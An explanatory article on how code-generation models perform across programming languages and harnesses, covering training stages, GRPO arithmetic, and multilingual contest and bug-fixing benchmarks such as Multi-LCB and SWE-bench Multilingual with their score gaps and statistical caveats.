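# Robustness of code-generation models across programming languages, frameworks and coding styles

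## What coding models are trained on and what counts as a change of context

A code-generation model is a large language model that writes programs from descriptions in ordinary language or edits existing code. Programmers use dozens of languages and many thousands of libraries, but the models' training data is heavily skewed towards a few of them. A model is robust if it still performs well when the language, libraries, coding style or surrounding tools differ from those in its training data.

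The gap between training and use goes back to Codex, the first well-known code-generation model, which OpenAI presented in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021). Its descendants went into the programming assistant GitHub Copilot. OpenAI trained Codex on 159 GB of Python and tested it on 164 short Python problems. It solved 28.8% of them at the first attempt, while the general-purpose GPT-3 solved none. Because the training data and the test were both in Python, the result did not show how well Codex would do in other languages.

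### The three stages of training

Developers now usually train a coding model in three stages. *Parallel-SFT* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists these as pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

Pretraining uses by far the most text of any training stage. Developers split code and prose into tokens (a word, part of a word, a bracket) and have the model predict each token from the ones before it. After every batch, the training program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the tokens that actually came next slightly more probable. StarCoder2-15B, an open model, processed 4.1 trillion tokens in pretraining (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024, *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*). Nobody grades the code at this stage, and patterns that are frequent in the data become probable in the output.

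Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers. Each example pairs an instruction, such as a request for a sorting function, with a good response. The datasets are much smaller than those used in pretraining. Wu and colleagues, for example, used 939,000 examples, of which 142,000 concerned code.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own attempts at a problem instead of imitating a given answer, and a program called the verifier scores them. For code, the verifier normally compiles and runs each attempt and compares the results with a set of tests. The gains can be large. In one of the training runs in *MCP-Universe RL* (2026), the success rate at fixing reported bugs in real projects rose from about 0.11 to about 0.43 over 60 training steps. The average response grew from 13,000 to 33,000 tokens because the model took more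 investigative steps before it edited anything.

Because this last stage relies on a verifier, each task depends on a particular software setup. A Fortran file can go into a pretraining set as it is, but a Fortran task for reinforcement learning needs a compiler, the right libraries and tests that give the same result every time. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) points out that such environments take a lot of work to build even for one language, and that the work multiplies across languages because each has its own build systems and test runners.

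### How a reward changes the model

A common method for the reinforcement learning stage is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization. The model writes a group of attempts at the same problem, and GRPO scores each attempt against the rest of its group. The score is the attempt's advantage:

A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / std(R)

R_i is the reward of attempt i, here 1 if the program passes all its tests and 0 otherwise. The mean and standard deviation are computed over the whole group. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) gives the standard deviation as the square root of the rewards' average squared distance from the group mean.

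Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two pass. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The average squared distance from the mean is (2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²) / 8 = 0.1875, and its square root is 0.433. Each passing attempt therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73, and each failing attempt has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. Training then makes the tokens of the two passing programs more probable and those of the six failing programs less probable. If only one attempt had passed, its advantage would have been 2.65, because a passing attempt gets a larger advantage when fewer attempts pass.

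If all eight attempts fail, or all eight pass, every reward equals the mean, so the numerators and the standard deviation are all zero and the formula gives 0/0. Implementations avoid this by adding a small constant to the denominator, as in *MDP-GRPO* (2026), so every advantage is exactly zero. The model then learns nothing from the eight program runs about which tokens to prefer. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, therefore discards such groups and keeps sampling problems until the batch contains only groups with both passes and failures.

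If a model solves 25% of its attempts at a problem, all the attempts in a group of eight fail about 10% of the time. If it solves 1%, they all fail 92% of the time, and even a group of sixteen fails completely 85% of the time. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that discarding groups whose attempts all succeed or all fail biases training towards problems of middling difficulty. Problems in a language where the model rarely writes a working program are mostly too hard to fall in that range. Developers also remove problems that have become too easy. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes dropping software tasks that a reference model solved reliably.

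A second limit is that GRPO caps how far one update can move a single token's probability, typically at 20% up or down. *DAPO* gives the example of a token with probability 0.01, which can rise only to 0.012, while a token already at 0.9 can rise to 1 without reaching the cap. The paper deals with mathematics problems, but a correct, seldom-used idiom in a rare language is presumably also a low-probability token, and it would need many successful attempts to become common.

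### Which languages the material covers

The largest public collection of code for pretraining is The Stack v2, which Lozhkov and colleagues built from the Software Heritage archive. It covers 619 programming languages, but Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Agnostics* that ten of them make up more than 90% of the collection.

| Language | Share of The Stack v2 |
|---|---|
| JavaScript | 17.04% |
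| Java | 8.38% |
| C++ | 5.41% |
| Python | 3.56% |
| Lua | 0.53% |
| R | 0.35% |
| Julia | 0.10% |
| Fortran | 0.07% |

Languages with much public code, such as the four at the top, are high-resource languages; those with little are low-resource languages.

These shares describe the collection before its final cleaning, and no model trains on exactly this mix. After filtering, Lozhkov and colleagues had about 480 GB of Java, 277 GB of JavaScript and 191 GB of Python. They then cut Java and JavaScript to 200 GB each so that the big languages were closer in size. The collection still had only 15 GB of Lua, under 4 GB of Fortran and under 2 GB of Julia.

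Scarce training data is an obvious reason for weak results in Julia and Fortran, but the amount of data does not explain why models do best in Python. *Multi-LCB* (Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on the same contest problems in twelve languages. Average scores were highest in Python, although The Stack v2 holds nearly five times as much JavaScript. That count leaves out some Python, because data scientists write much of theirs in notebooks, which Lozhkov and colleagues gathered separately. The notebooks came to about 33 billion tokens, against 775 billion for the source files of all languages, so including them narrows the gap with JavaScript but does not close it.

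Python is not especially easy to predict either. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, trained 420 small models, each on one of seven languages, and estimated the prediction error that would remain with unlimited data and model size. It was lowest for C# and highest for Python, whose programmers have more ways of writing the same thing. Python also gained the most from larger models and more data, so scale may account for part of Python's lead over other languages. However, the study measured how well the models predicted text, not whether the programs they wrote worked.

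Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues point to the later stages of training as a second cause. Writing good example answers and reliable verifiers requires people who know the language well, and they are hard to find for rare languages. The known training sets fit this account. Badertdinov and colleagues describe several earlier collections of reinforcement learning tasks, including SWE-Gym and SWE-smith, that consist of Python projects. The set in *Doing More with Less Tokens* (2026), which its makers call multilingual, has 640 tasks, of which 352 are in Python and 38 in Java. Newer sets cover more languages. *GLM-5* (2026) reports over 10,000 environments in nine languages, and Badertdinov and colleagues released 32,079 tasks in twenty.

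### Five changes of context

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it receives in use. For coding models it takes at least five forms, which one small task can illustrate. A programmer has a shop's table of orders and wants a web page that lists how much each customer has spent, with the grand total in the last row. In the starting version, the model works in Python with the web framework Flask and version 1.5 of the data library pandas, and it replies with the finished file.

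| What changes | New setting | What the model must do differently |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Go | Declare types, handle errors explicitly and add up the amounts without pandas |
| Framework | Django | Register the page's address in a routing file and read the orders through Django's database layer |
| Library version | pandas 2 | Add the last row with `concat`, because the old `append` method no longer exists |
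| Coding style | A project with other names, layout and helper functions | Follow the same logic in a different form, and write new code to match |
| Harness | An agent program with a command line and an editing tool | Find the right file, send the change in the tool's format and run the tests |

The harness, which some papers call a scaffold, is the program around a model that gives it tools, prompts and a control loop. Changing the harness affects how the model produces a web page but not which page is correct. A change of style can also leave the program's behaviour the same. Edits that change how code looks but not what it does are called semantics-preserving, and a drop in score after one is hard to excuse. A new language, framework or version, however, makes the old answer wrong.

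Real cases mix these forms. A move from Python to C++ in an existing project also brings a new build system and new test tools. Badertdinov and colleagues had to add an explicit rebuild step for C and C++, because otherwise the tests would have run the old program without the fix.

Whether a task counts as a change of context also depends on which training stage it is compared with. Java is plentiful in pretraining data but nearly absent from the 640-task set just mentioned, so a Java task is a change of context relative to that set but not to pretraining. Researchers study this by training a model in a source language and testing it in a different target language. Any improvement that carries over from one context to another is called transfer.

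### What the scores measure

Most results on short problems use pass@1, the share of problems that a model solves with a single attempt. Because single attempts vary, researchers usually take several and average. Chen and colleagues gave the general formula for k attempts. If c out of n sampled programs are correct, the estimate for one problem is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For the earlier example, with two correct programs out of eight, pass@1 is 2/8 = 25% and pass@2 is 1 − 15/28, or about 46%. The difference can be great: Codex went from 28.8% with one attempt per problem to 70.2% with a hundred.

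The usual measure for work on existing software is the resolved rate, the share of real issues for which the model's patch passes the tests. Badertdinov and colleagues build such tasks from changes that a project's maintainers have already accepted. They separate each change into the fix and its tests, run the full test suite without the fix and then with it, and keep the task only if at least one test goes from failing to passing. They repeat the runs three times to exclude unstable tests. Many projects also check that the tests that passed before still pass, so that a patch doesn't count as a fix if it breaks something else. The measure's accuracy depends on the tests, and a correct fix sometimes fails them because it gives a function a different name from the one they use.

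Neither measure is meaningful if the training data contains the test problems or their solutions, a problem called contamination. Chen and colleagues wrote their 164 problems by hand to avoid this, after finding more than ten public repositories with solutions to problems from the contest site Codeforces. Lozhkov and colleagues searched their training files for known test problems and deleted the matches. Ivanova and colleagues used problems published after the models' training data ends. Contamination can also distort comparisons between languages. If the leaked solutions are mostly in Python, the Python score rises and the gap to other languages looks wider than it is.

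### A harder task or a less familiar language

A model that scores 60% in Python and 40% in Rust may have learned Rust less well. It may also face a harder task, since Rust's compiler rejects programs for errors in types and memory handling that Python would let through to run time. Training on more Rust code helps with the first problem but cannot remove the second.

Ivanova and colleagues use identical problems across languages, which removes one source of confusion but not all. They concede that some languages may suit certain problems better. They also found more crashes in Java, C# and Go than in Python, and reading input takes more code in those three languages.

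Comparing models helps separate the difficulty of a language from a model's command of it. On contest problems from February to May 2025, the open model GPT-OSS-120B, at its medium reasoning setting, scored 71.1% in Python and 70.5% in Rust. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 74.0% and 47.7% on the same problems. Any extra work Rust demands barely lowered GPT-OSS-120B's score, so most of Qwen3-235B-Thinking's 26.3-point gap must come from its weaker command of Rust.

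The kind of error is another, weaker clue. Ivanova and colleagues found that wrong answers were the most common failure in almost every language, which suggests a problem with the algorithm, while compilation errors were much more common in C++, Java, Rust and Go than in Python. Compilation errors are ambiguous, because a strict compiler also catches mistakes that would produce wrong answers in Python. Invented or misused built-in functions are better evidence of weak knowledge of the language. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues found misused built-in functions in 60% of the OCaml programs they sampled from the small model Qwen 3 4B.

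With real projects the problem is harder, because the tasks differ between languages. Badertdinov and colleagues accepted projects in common languages only if they had at least 25 stars on GitHub and 15 closed issues. For rare languages they required only 10 stars and one closed issue, since few projects would otherwise have remained. A difference in resolved rate between Java and a rare language therefore reflects the choice of projects as well as the model. Comparing one model's results on the same tasks in the same language before and after extra training avoids this, because only the model changes.

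## The same contest problems in twelve languages

Programming contests are useful for comparing languages because problem statements rarely depend on the language of the answer. LiveCodeBench, a standard test of code generation, collects problems and their release dates from the contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces, but it accepts answers only in Python. Multi-LCB, by Ivanova and colleagues, extends it to C++, C#, Java, Rust, Go, TypeScript, JavaScript, Ruby, PHP, Kotlin and Scala.

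### One set of tests for every language

AtCoder and Codeforces problems require a complete program that reads text from standard input and prints its answer, so their tests work in any language. LeetCode problems require a single function, and LiveCodeBench's tests call that function with Python values. Porting these tests directly requires a function signature and calling code for every problem in every language, which some earlier multilingual benchmarks produced by translation.

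Ivanova and colleagues turned the LeetCode tests into text instead. They wrote each list as its elements separated by spaces, and began each table with a line giving the number of rows. For example, one LeetCode problem passes the list [3, 2, 2] and the number 2 to a function and expects 3. In Multi-LCB, the program reads "3 2 2" from the first line and "2" from the second, and must print 3.

The testing program then needs only a command to compile and run code in each language. The statement, examples and hidden tests are the same for every model and language, with limits of 6 seconds and 4 GB of memory per test. The authors manually inspected about 500 problems and found no inconsistencies caused by language-dependent features. Their Python scores were within about three points, on average, of the published LiveCodeBench scores. This agreement supports the conversion for Python but does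 not test it in the other languages.

### Average scores and individual models

The main comparison uses problems from February to May 2025. The published percentages are consistent with a set of 131 problems, so each problem accounts for about 0.8 percentage points. Mean pass@1 over ten runs was 48.2% in Python, about 44% in Java and C++, between 33% and 39% in most of the other languages, and lowest in Scala, at below 29%.

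A few models account for much of Python's lead. Four of the 24 entries have far larger score drops outside Python than the rest: two Nemotron models from NVIDIA and two smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning they were trained to imitate its answers. Without those four, the averages are 47% in Python and 46% in both Java and C++, but only 38% in Rust and 33% in Scala.

The individual scores vary much more than the averages:

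| Model | Python | C++ | Java | Go | C# | Rust | Scala |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B (medium reasoning) | 71.1 | 72.3 | 70.4 | 69.9 | 57.3 | 70.5 | 54.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 74.0 | 75.8 | 73.9 | 56.7 | 66.5 | 47.7 | 57.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 66.3 | 68.0 | 67.8 | 55.0 | 61.6 | 63.1 | 62.3 |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B | 64.4 | 44.2 | 40.8 | 11.5 | 29.9 | 2.8 | 6.0 |

The top three models did slightly better in C++ than in Python, though by less than the variation between runs. OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B scored within two points of DeepSeek-R1-0528 in Python but 60 points below it in Rust.

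### What the models imitated

This comparison is especially informative because one model was trained on the other's answers. According to NVIDIA's model card *OpenReasoning Nemotron 7B*, which covers the whole family, NVIDIA started from Qwen2.5 models and used only supervised fine-tuning, on five million answers by DeepSeek-R1-0528 to questions in code, mathematics and science. The card does not list the programming languages of the code answers, but its sample coding prompt restricts the model to Python. The Nemotron model thus matched DeepSeek-R1-0528 in Python but acquired almost none of its ability in Rust.

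The programming language of the training examples is a likely cause, based on a controlled experiment by other NVIDIA researchers. In *OpenCodeReasoning-II*, Ahmad, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on DeepSeek-R1's solutions to about 34,000 contest problems. They used 1.4 million Python solutions, 1.1 million C++ solutions, or both, and tested the resulting models on 279 problems in both languages.

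| Model size | Language of the examples | Python pass@1 | C++ pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Python | 54.9 | 1.7 |
| 7B | C++ | 36.0 | 45.3 |
| 7B | Both | 55.2 | 51.9 |
| 32B | Python | 60.5 | 16.0 |
| 32B | C++ | 56.6 | 56.4 |
| 32B | Both | 62.1 | 59.4 |

Models trained only on Python examples did poorly in C++. Training only on C++ transferred better to Python, especially in the larger model. The 32B model trained on C++ came within four points of its Python-trained counterpart in Python, while the 7B model fell 19 points short. Ahmad and colleagues say that dataset size does not fully explain the asymmetry, and they do not identify its cause. Adding C++ examples to the Python training data did not lower Python scores and removed most of the gap in C++.

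However, imitation does not necessarily cause a collapse in languages outside the examples. OlympicCoder, from the Open-R1 project, was also trained by imitation. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that its training set had nearly 100,000 DeepSeek-R1 solutions in C++ and Python. On Multi-LCB problems from July 2024 to May 2025, the 32B version scored 51.3% in Python and 34.0% in Rust, which was not in its contest data. OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B scored 69.8% in Python and 1.8% in Rust on the same problems. The two models also differ in ways other than the languages of their examples. OlympicCoder started from a version of Qwen2.5 specialised in code and was trained on far fewer examples, so fine-tuning had less opportunity to overwrite the model's earlier training. Python and C++ are still the usual languages for this kind of training data. NVIDIA's later *Nemotron-Cascade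 2* (2026) uses 1.9 million Python and 1.0 million C++ solutions by GPT-OSS-120B, plus 1.3 million Python examples with tool calls.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes training GPT-OSS-120B with reinforcement learning methods similar to those used for the reasoning model o3, on problems from coding, mathematics, science and other fields. The description names no programming languages. GPT-OSS-120B shows that a model can go through reinforcement learning and remain nearly as good in Rust as in Python, but this evenness could equally come from broad pretraining or from a reward that covered many languages. It is just as hard to tell from Qwen3-235B-Thinking's scores which training stage made it weak in Rust. The Multi-LCB results therefore support hardly any firm conclusions about reinforcement learning, though they do support one about narrow imitation.

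### Is it overfitting to Python?

Ivanova and colleagues call the pattern "Python overfitting", by which they mean that skill in Python fails to carry over to other languages. "Specialisation" would be a better word. Overfitting usually means that a model fits its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones, and Qwen3-235B-Thinking solved 74% of recent problems in Python, so it has not overfitted in that sense.

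Given ten attempts per problem, Qwen3-235B-Thinking solved 82.4% of the problems at least once in Rust and 87.0% in Python, which reduced its 26-point gap to less than five. Gaps tend to narrow as scores approach the maximum, but the model's Ruby score was still only 71.8%. It can evidently solve most of these problems in Rust but often fails on a given attempt. OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B improved similarly in Java, from 40.8% to 74.1%, but reached only 18.3% in Rust. That low score could reflect either weak ability in Rust or a strong tendency to answer in Python.

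Results from older models without a reasoning stage also support the paper's explanation that later training is responsible. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scored 27.5% in Python and 30.5% in Java, and Seed-Coder-8B scored 22.1% and 26.0%. If their training data favored Python, that did not give them a lead in Python on these problems.

Some of the gaps probably come from the test setup. The uniform time limit is unlikely to explain Python's lead, since Python programs usually run far more slowly than equivalent programs in C++ or Rust. Compiler versions are a more serious concern. The paper's main text gives current versions of Java and C#, while its appendix lists Java 8, the older Mono system for C#, and Scala 2.11.8, which dates from 2016. If the appendix is right, a correct program in modern C# or Scala could fail to compile. GPT-OSS-120B scored lowest in those two languages. The low Scala average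 is therefore weak evidence that models write Scala poorly, although DeepSeek-R1-0528 reached 62.3% in Scala, so good results are possible with this setup.

Input and output handling can matter even more. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scored 28.8% in TypeScript and 6.3% in JavaScript, even though TypeScript is JavaScript with type annotations and a model that can write it can also write JavaScript. Multi-LCB runs the two languages in different environments, Deno and Node.js, where programs commonly read input in different ways. Most likely, the model's usual way of reading input or presenting its code failed in one of them. Ivanova and colleagues acknowledge that formatting failures can be mistaken for problem-solving failures.

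Leaked solutions explain less of the gap between languages. Scores were generally higher on older problems, which the paper attributes partly to contamination and partly to problems becoming harder. If leaked Python solutions had produced the language gap, it should be wider on old problems, but Qwen3-235B-Thinking's gap between Python and Rust was 26.8 points on the full set of 1,055 problems and 26.3 on the newest ones. Leaks are harder to rule out for GPT-OSS-120B, because the paper gives its approximate training cutoff as 5 August 2025, after the last test problem. OpenAI released the model that day, so the true cutoff must be earlier.

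Multi-LCB tested only open models, the newest of which date from the summer of 2025. The gaps it found between languages are therefore not direct evidence about the strongest systems of 2026.

### What an unfamiliar language costs an agent

Later models can make up for an unreliable first attempt by running their code and correcting it. In *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*, Wu, Anderson and Guha (2026) measured how much work this takes in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml, which has much less public code than the other three. They gave 100 LiveCodeBench problems that already used text input and output to five models working as agents, so each model could issue commands, read the results and try again. The agents saw all the tests and had a script to run them. Each session had a limit of 40 turns and ten minutes.

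The strongest models did almost equally well in every language. GPT-5.5 and the open model GLM-5.2 each produced a fully correct program at some point for at least 97 of the 100 problems in each one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 92 in Python and 95 or 96 in the others. Among the smaller open models, Qwen3.6-35B dropped from 84 in Python to 77 in OCaml, and Gemma-4-26B dropped from 84 to 62. These figures are not comparable with Multi-LCB's because the agents had visible tests and repeated attempts, and the sample included older problems.

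The number of tokens varied more. Hard problems take more tokens in any language, so Wu, Anderson and Guha fitted a statistical model in which every problem has its own baseline cost:

log(output tokens) = baseline of the problem + effect of the language + random variation

Python's effect is set at zero, and raising e to the power of another language's effect gives that language's token count as a multiple of Python's. For example, an effect of 0.262 means e^0.262 = 1.30, or 30% more tokens than Python for the same problem.

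| Model | Java | Rust | OCaml |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.85* | 1.07* | 1.44 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 1.21 | 1.20 | 1.69 |
| GLM-5.2 | 1.34 | 1.57 | 1.54 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.30 | 1.36 | 1.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.18 | 1.16 | 1.28 |

\* No statistically significant difference from Python.

OCaml cost significantly more than Python for every model, but Rust cost slightly more than OCaml for GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5.

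For the three open models together, the median session used 2,972 tokens in Java and 6,706 in OCaml, even though the median final program was about the same length in both languages (276 tokens in Java and 272 in OCaml). Most of the output was reasoning, testing and correction.

To see how the models used their tokens, the researchers ran the tests on every intermediate version of each program. Gemma-4-26B got stuck on OCaml's syntax and types. Of its failing OCaml versions, 92% did not compile, so its algorithm was rarely tested. On one problem it made 14 unsuccessful revisions, half of them alternating between exact copies of two earlier attempts. It then found and fixed the specific OCaml error, and the same algorithm passed every test. It looped without progress like this on 71% of its OCaml problems and on 15% to 19% of its problems in the other languages. For Qwen3.6-35B, the figures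 were 60% in OCaml and 8% to 12% in the other languages.

The stronger models had the same trouble, but less of it. GPT-5.5's first Python program was correct for 90 of the 100 problems. Its first OCaml program failed some or all of the tests on at least 27 problems, and a tenth of its work steps in OCaml dealt with matters such as file conventions and the build system.

Agents also worked out solutions in Python before translating them. GPT-5.5 ran Python code while working on 27% of the OCaml problems, 19% of the Rust problems and 18% of the Java problems. On one hard problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 spent 23 turns exploring in Python, then wrote an OCaml program that immediately passed all 42 tests. Working in Python first uses extra tokens, but it lets the model do the difficult reasoning in the language it handles best.

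Some of the wasted tokens had little to do with unfamiliarity with the language. Gemma-4-26B often kept rewriting programs that were already correct, most of all in Python. In nearly all the sessions where it solved the problem but didn't see the tests pass, it had never run the test script. Its extra Python tokens raise the baseline for comparison, which may be why this model doesn't seem to use more tokens in Java and Rust than in Python.

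The multiples describe a typical problem, and a user's total token use can differ from them because a few hard problems consume a large share of the tokens. Including tokens from failed sessions, GPT-5.5 used 1,998 tokens per solved problem in Python, 2,181 in OCaml and 2,630 in Rust. Among the four languages, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used the most tokens per solved problem in Python, at 6,099, compared with 5,648 in OCaml and 4,534 in Rust.

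## Fixing bugs in real projects outside Python

To solve a contest problem, a model writes one short program from scratch. Much professional programming consists of changing code that other people wrote, which requires finding the right file, working with the project's build system and avoiding breaking features that already work. Benchmarks for this kind of work began in Python. SWE-bench, the best known, has 2,294 issues (bug reports and feature requests) from 12 Python projects. Its subset SWE-bench Verified has 500 issues that human reviewers judged to be clearly described and fairly tested.

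### How an issue becomes a test

Each task has four parts: a copy of the project from just before the fix, the text of the issue, the developers' own fix, and the tests they added with it. The model receives only the first two. *MULTI-SWT-BENCH* (Kusama, Nakashima and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from the JavaScript date library Day.js. When a programmer loaded two of its plugins together, a function that should have returned "4 months ago" returned "Infinity years ago". A successful patch makes the test for this bug pass and leaves the library's other tests passing. Benchmark builders call these fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests, respectively.

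*Multi-SWE-bench* (2025), from ByteDance, extended the method to Java, TypeScript, JavaScript, Go, Rust, C and C++. Its builders ran the tests with and without each fix, much as Badertdinov and colleagues did, and dropped any task whose fix made a passing test fail. Sixty-eight programmers, each with at least two years' experience in the relevant language, checked the remaining 2,456 tasks by hand and kept 1,632. The work took about a year.

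SWE-bench Multilingual, which Kabir Khandpur built with the SWE-bench team in 2025, has 300 tasks from 42 projects in nine languages, none of them Python. Khandpur discarded about 30% of the projects he considered because they would not build on his machine or took too long to build or test. He also rejected issues whose tests would have failed valid solutions, for instance by requiring a specific error message.

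### The gap in 2025

On Multi-SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet resolved 44.6% of the Python issues, which came from SWE-bench Verified, but 14.1% of the Java issues and 2.0% of the JavaScript issues. These scores come from MagentLess, a harness adapted from a Python tool that first locates the faulty code and then writes a repair. Its parser could not reliably read a common way of writing JavaScript functions, and the file lists of some TypeScript projects were too long for the model's input. With the study's two other harnesses, the same model reached at most 23.4% in Java and 5.1% in JavaScript, compared with 45.8% and 52.2% in Python with those harnesses. The faults of MagentLess were therefore not the main cause of the gap, although all three harnesses were originally designed for Python.

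The tasks also differed in difficulty. Reviewers estimated how long a programmer would need to fix each issue, and *Multi-SWE-bench* classifies issues that would take an hour or more as hard. By that standard, 241 of the 356 JavaScript tasks were hard, compared with 45 of the 500 Python tasks.

The published figures allow a rough correction. With MagentLess, Claude 3.7 Sonnet resolved 64.4% of the easy Python issues, 35.6% of the medium ones and 11.1% of the hard ones. Had it done equally well at each level in JavaScript, which has 10 easy, 105 medium and 241 hard tasks, its score would have been

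(10 × 64.4% + 105 × 35.6% + 241 × 11.1%) / 356 = 19.8%

The same calculation for the other languages gives the last column of this table.

| Language | Tasks | Hard tasks | Resolved | Expected at Python's rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 500 | 9% | 44.6% | 44.6% |
| Java | 128 | 28% | 14.1% | 34.8% |
| Go | 428 | 31% | 5.8% | 37.4% |
| Rust | 239 | 20% | 5.4% | 38.8% |
| TypeScript | 224 | 29% | 3.6% | 37.9% |
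| C++ | 129 | 33% | 3.1% | 33.9% |
| C | 128 | 34% | 2.3% | 34.0% |
| JavaScript | 356 | 68% | 2.0% | 19.8% |

The mix of difficulty levels accounts for more than half of the gap between Python and JavaScript, about a third of the gap between Python and Java, and less of the gap for the other languages. A large gap remains after correcting for this mix. The time estimates are crude, and hard fixes were longer in JavaScript than in Python (92 lines on average against 56). But medium fixes were about the same length in both languages, and the model resolved 3.8% of them in JavaScript and 35.6% in Python.

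It is less clear that the remaining gap is due to differences between the languages. The web framework Svelte supplies 272 of the 356 JavaScript tasks. GitHub's command-line tool supplies 397 of the 428 Go tasks, so the Go score almost entirely reflects performance on one program.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet resolved 43% of the tasks in SWE-bench Multilingual, compared with 63% in SWE-bench Verified. It did best in Rust (58%) and Java (53%), and worse in Go (31%) and in C and C++ combined (29%). On Multi-SWE-bench, the same model resolved at most 15.9% of the Rust tasks with any harness. The two multilingual benchmarks share four Rust projects, so unfamiliarity with Rust cannot explain a difference of more than 40 points. The size of the fixes probably explains much of it. The median fix in SWE-bench Multilingual changes 10 lines, whereas the medium-difficulty Rust fixes in Multi-SWE-bench average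 114 lines. An average can be well above a median, and the harnesses also differed, but the choice of issues evidently changed the Rust score by more than the 20-point difference between Multilingual and Verified.

### Near the ceiling in 2026

Most of that 20-point difference had disappeared about sixteen months after the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic's June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that Mythos 5 scored 92.2% on Multilingual and 95.5% on Verified. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 models has a section on Multilingual but none on Verified, where scores had little room left to improve.

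A difference of 3.3 points is small enough that the luck of which tasks went into each set could matter. If each set is a random sample of the issues it might have contained, the standard error of the difference between scores p₁ and p₂ on n₁ and n₂ tasks is

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

The standard error of the difference between 92.2% of 300 tasks and 95.5% of 500 is 1.8 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 6.8 points, so the data are compatible with no difference or with a difference of more than six points. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the difference was 20 points with a standard error of 3.6, which is far too large to be due to chance. The standard error formula assumes that tasks are independent, but tasks from the same project are not, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger in both cases.

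The gap between two scores also shrinks as both approach 100%, even if the ratio of their failure rates stays the same. Mythos 5 failed on 7.8% of the Multilingual tasks and 4.5% of the Verified tasks, a ratio of 1.7. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed on 57% and 37%, a ratio of 1.5. By this measure, the non-Python set was still harder for Mythos 5, by about as much as it was for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The change a user would notice is that failures had become rare in both sets.

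The remaining 3.3 points cannot be attributed to programming language, because the two sets share no tasks and may differ in difficulty and test quality. Ten Multilingual tasks with tests that reject correct fixes would account for all 3.3 points. Human reviewers had screened the Verified tasks for such faults, while Multilingual relied on Khandpur's own selection.

Multilingual and Verified are better suited to measuring change because their tasks stayed the same between 2025 and 2026. Scores rose by 49 points on Multilingual and about 33 on Verified, and a change in task difficulty cannot explain either rise. Verified had less room to improve because its scores started higher.

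### Tests where gaps remain

Other benchmarks still show large differences. Badertdinov and colleagues tested seven models on 300 of their automatically collected tasks, 60 in each of five languages, with three runs per task. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest overall score:

| Language | One attempt | 95% interval | At least one success in three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 36.1% | 24.0–48.3 | 36.7% |
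| Rust | 28.9% | 18.4–39.4 | 38.3% |
| JavaScript | 26.7% | 16.0–37.3 | 31.7% |
| Scala | 19.4% | 11.0–27.9 | 31.7% |
| Go | 15.0% | 7.3–22.7 | 25.0% |

The gap between Python and Go is 21 points, with an interval from about 7 to 36. Chance probably enlarged it, since Go had the lowest score of the four languages compared with Python. In Python, Opus 4.5 nearly always either solved an issue in all three runs or failed in all three. As the last column shows, repeated attempts added 10 to 12 points in Scala and Go, and in Rust they raised the model's score slightly above its Python score. As with Qwen3-235B-Thinking on contest problems in Rust, part of the gap comes from issues that the model solves only some of the time.

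The order of languages by score varies among the other six models. Three of the seven models scored higher in JavaScript than in Python, including GPT-5.2, at 24.4% against 20.6%. GPT-OSS-120B, which was about as good in Rust as in Python on contest problems, scored 8.9% in Python and 9.4% in both Rust and Go. All six models other than Opus 4.5 did worst in Scala, whereas Opus 4.5 did worst in Go. Those six models may be weaker in Scala, or the 60 Scala tasks may be harder.

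A language's score may also be lower because more of its tasks are faulty, rather than because models handle the language poorly. Some tests require a function name that the issue never mentions, and some issues depend on information behind a web link. Badertdinov and colleagues used a language model to label such tasks and compared a sample of them with clean tasks. Five models solved between 14% and 28% of the clean tasks at the first attempt, but at most 6% of the faulty ones.

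Wang, Ramalho and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench++*, also collected tasks automatically, 11,133 of them in eleven languages, and tested nine models on a subset of 1,782. They gave each model ten attempts per task and counted a task as solved if any attempt passed. Their text describes models as generally stronger in Python and Java and weaker in Go and C++. Their results table does not bear this out for every model:

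| Model | Python | Java | Go | Rust | C and C++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 43.6% | 41.8% | 24.0% | 22.9% | 30.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34.3% | 39.8% | 28.0% | 22.9% | 57.3% |
| Grok 4 | 34.3% | 38.8% | 17.0% | 22.9% | 7.0% |

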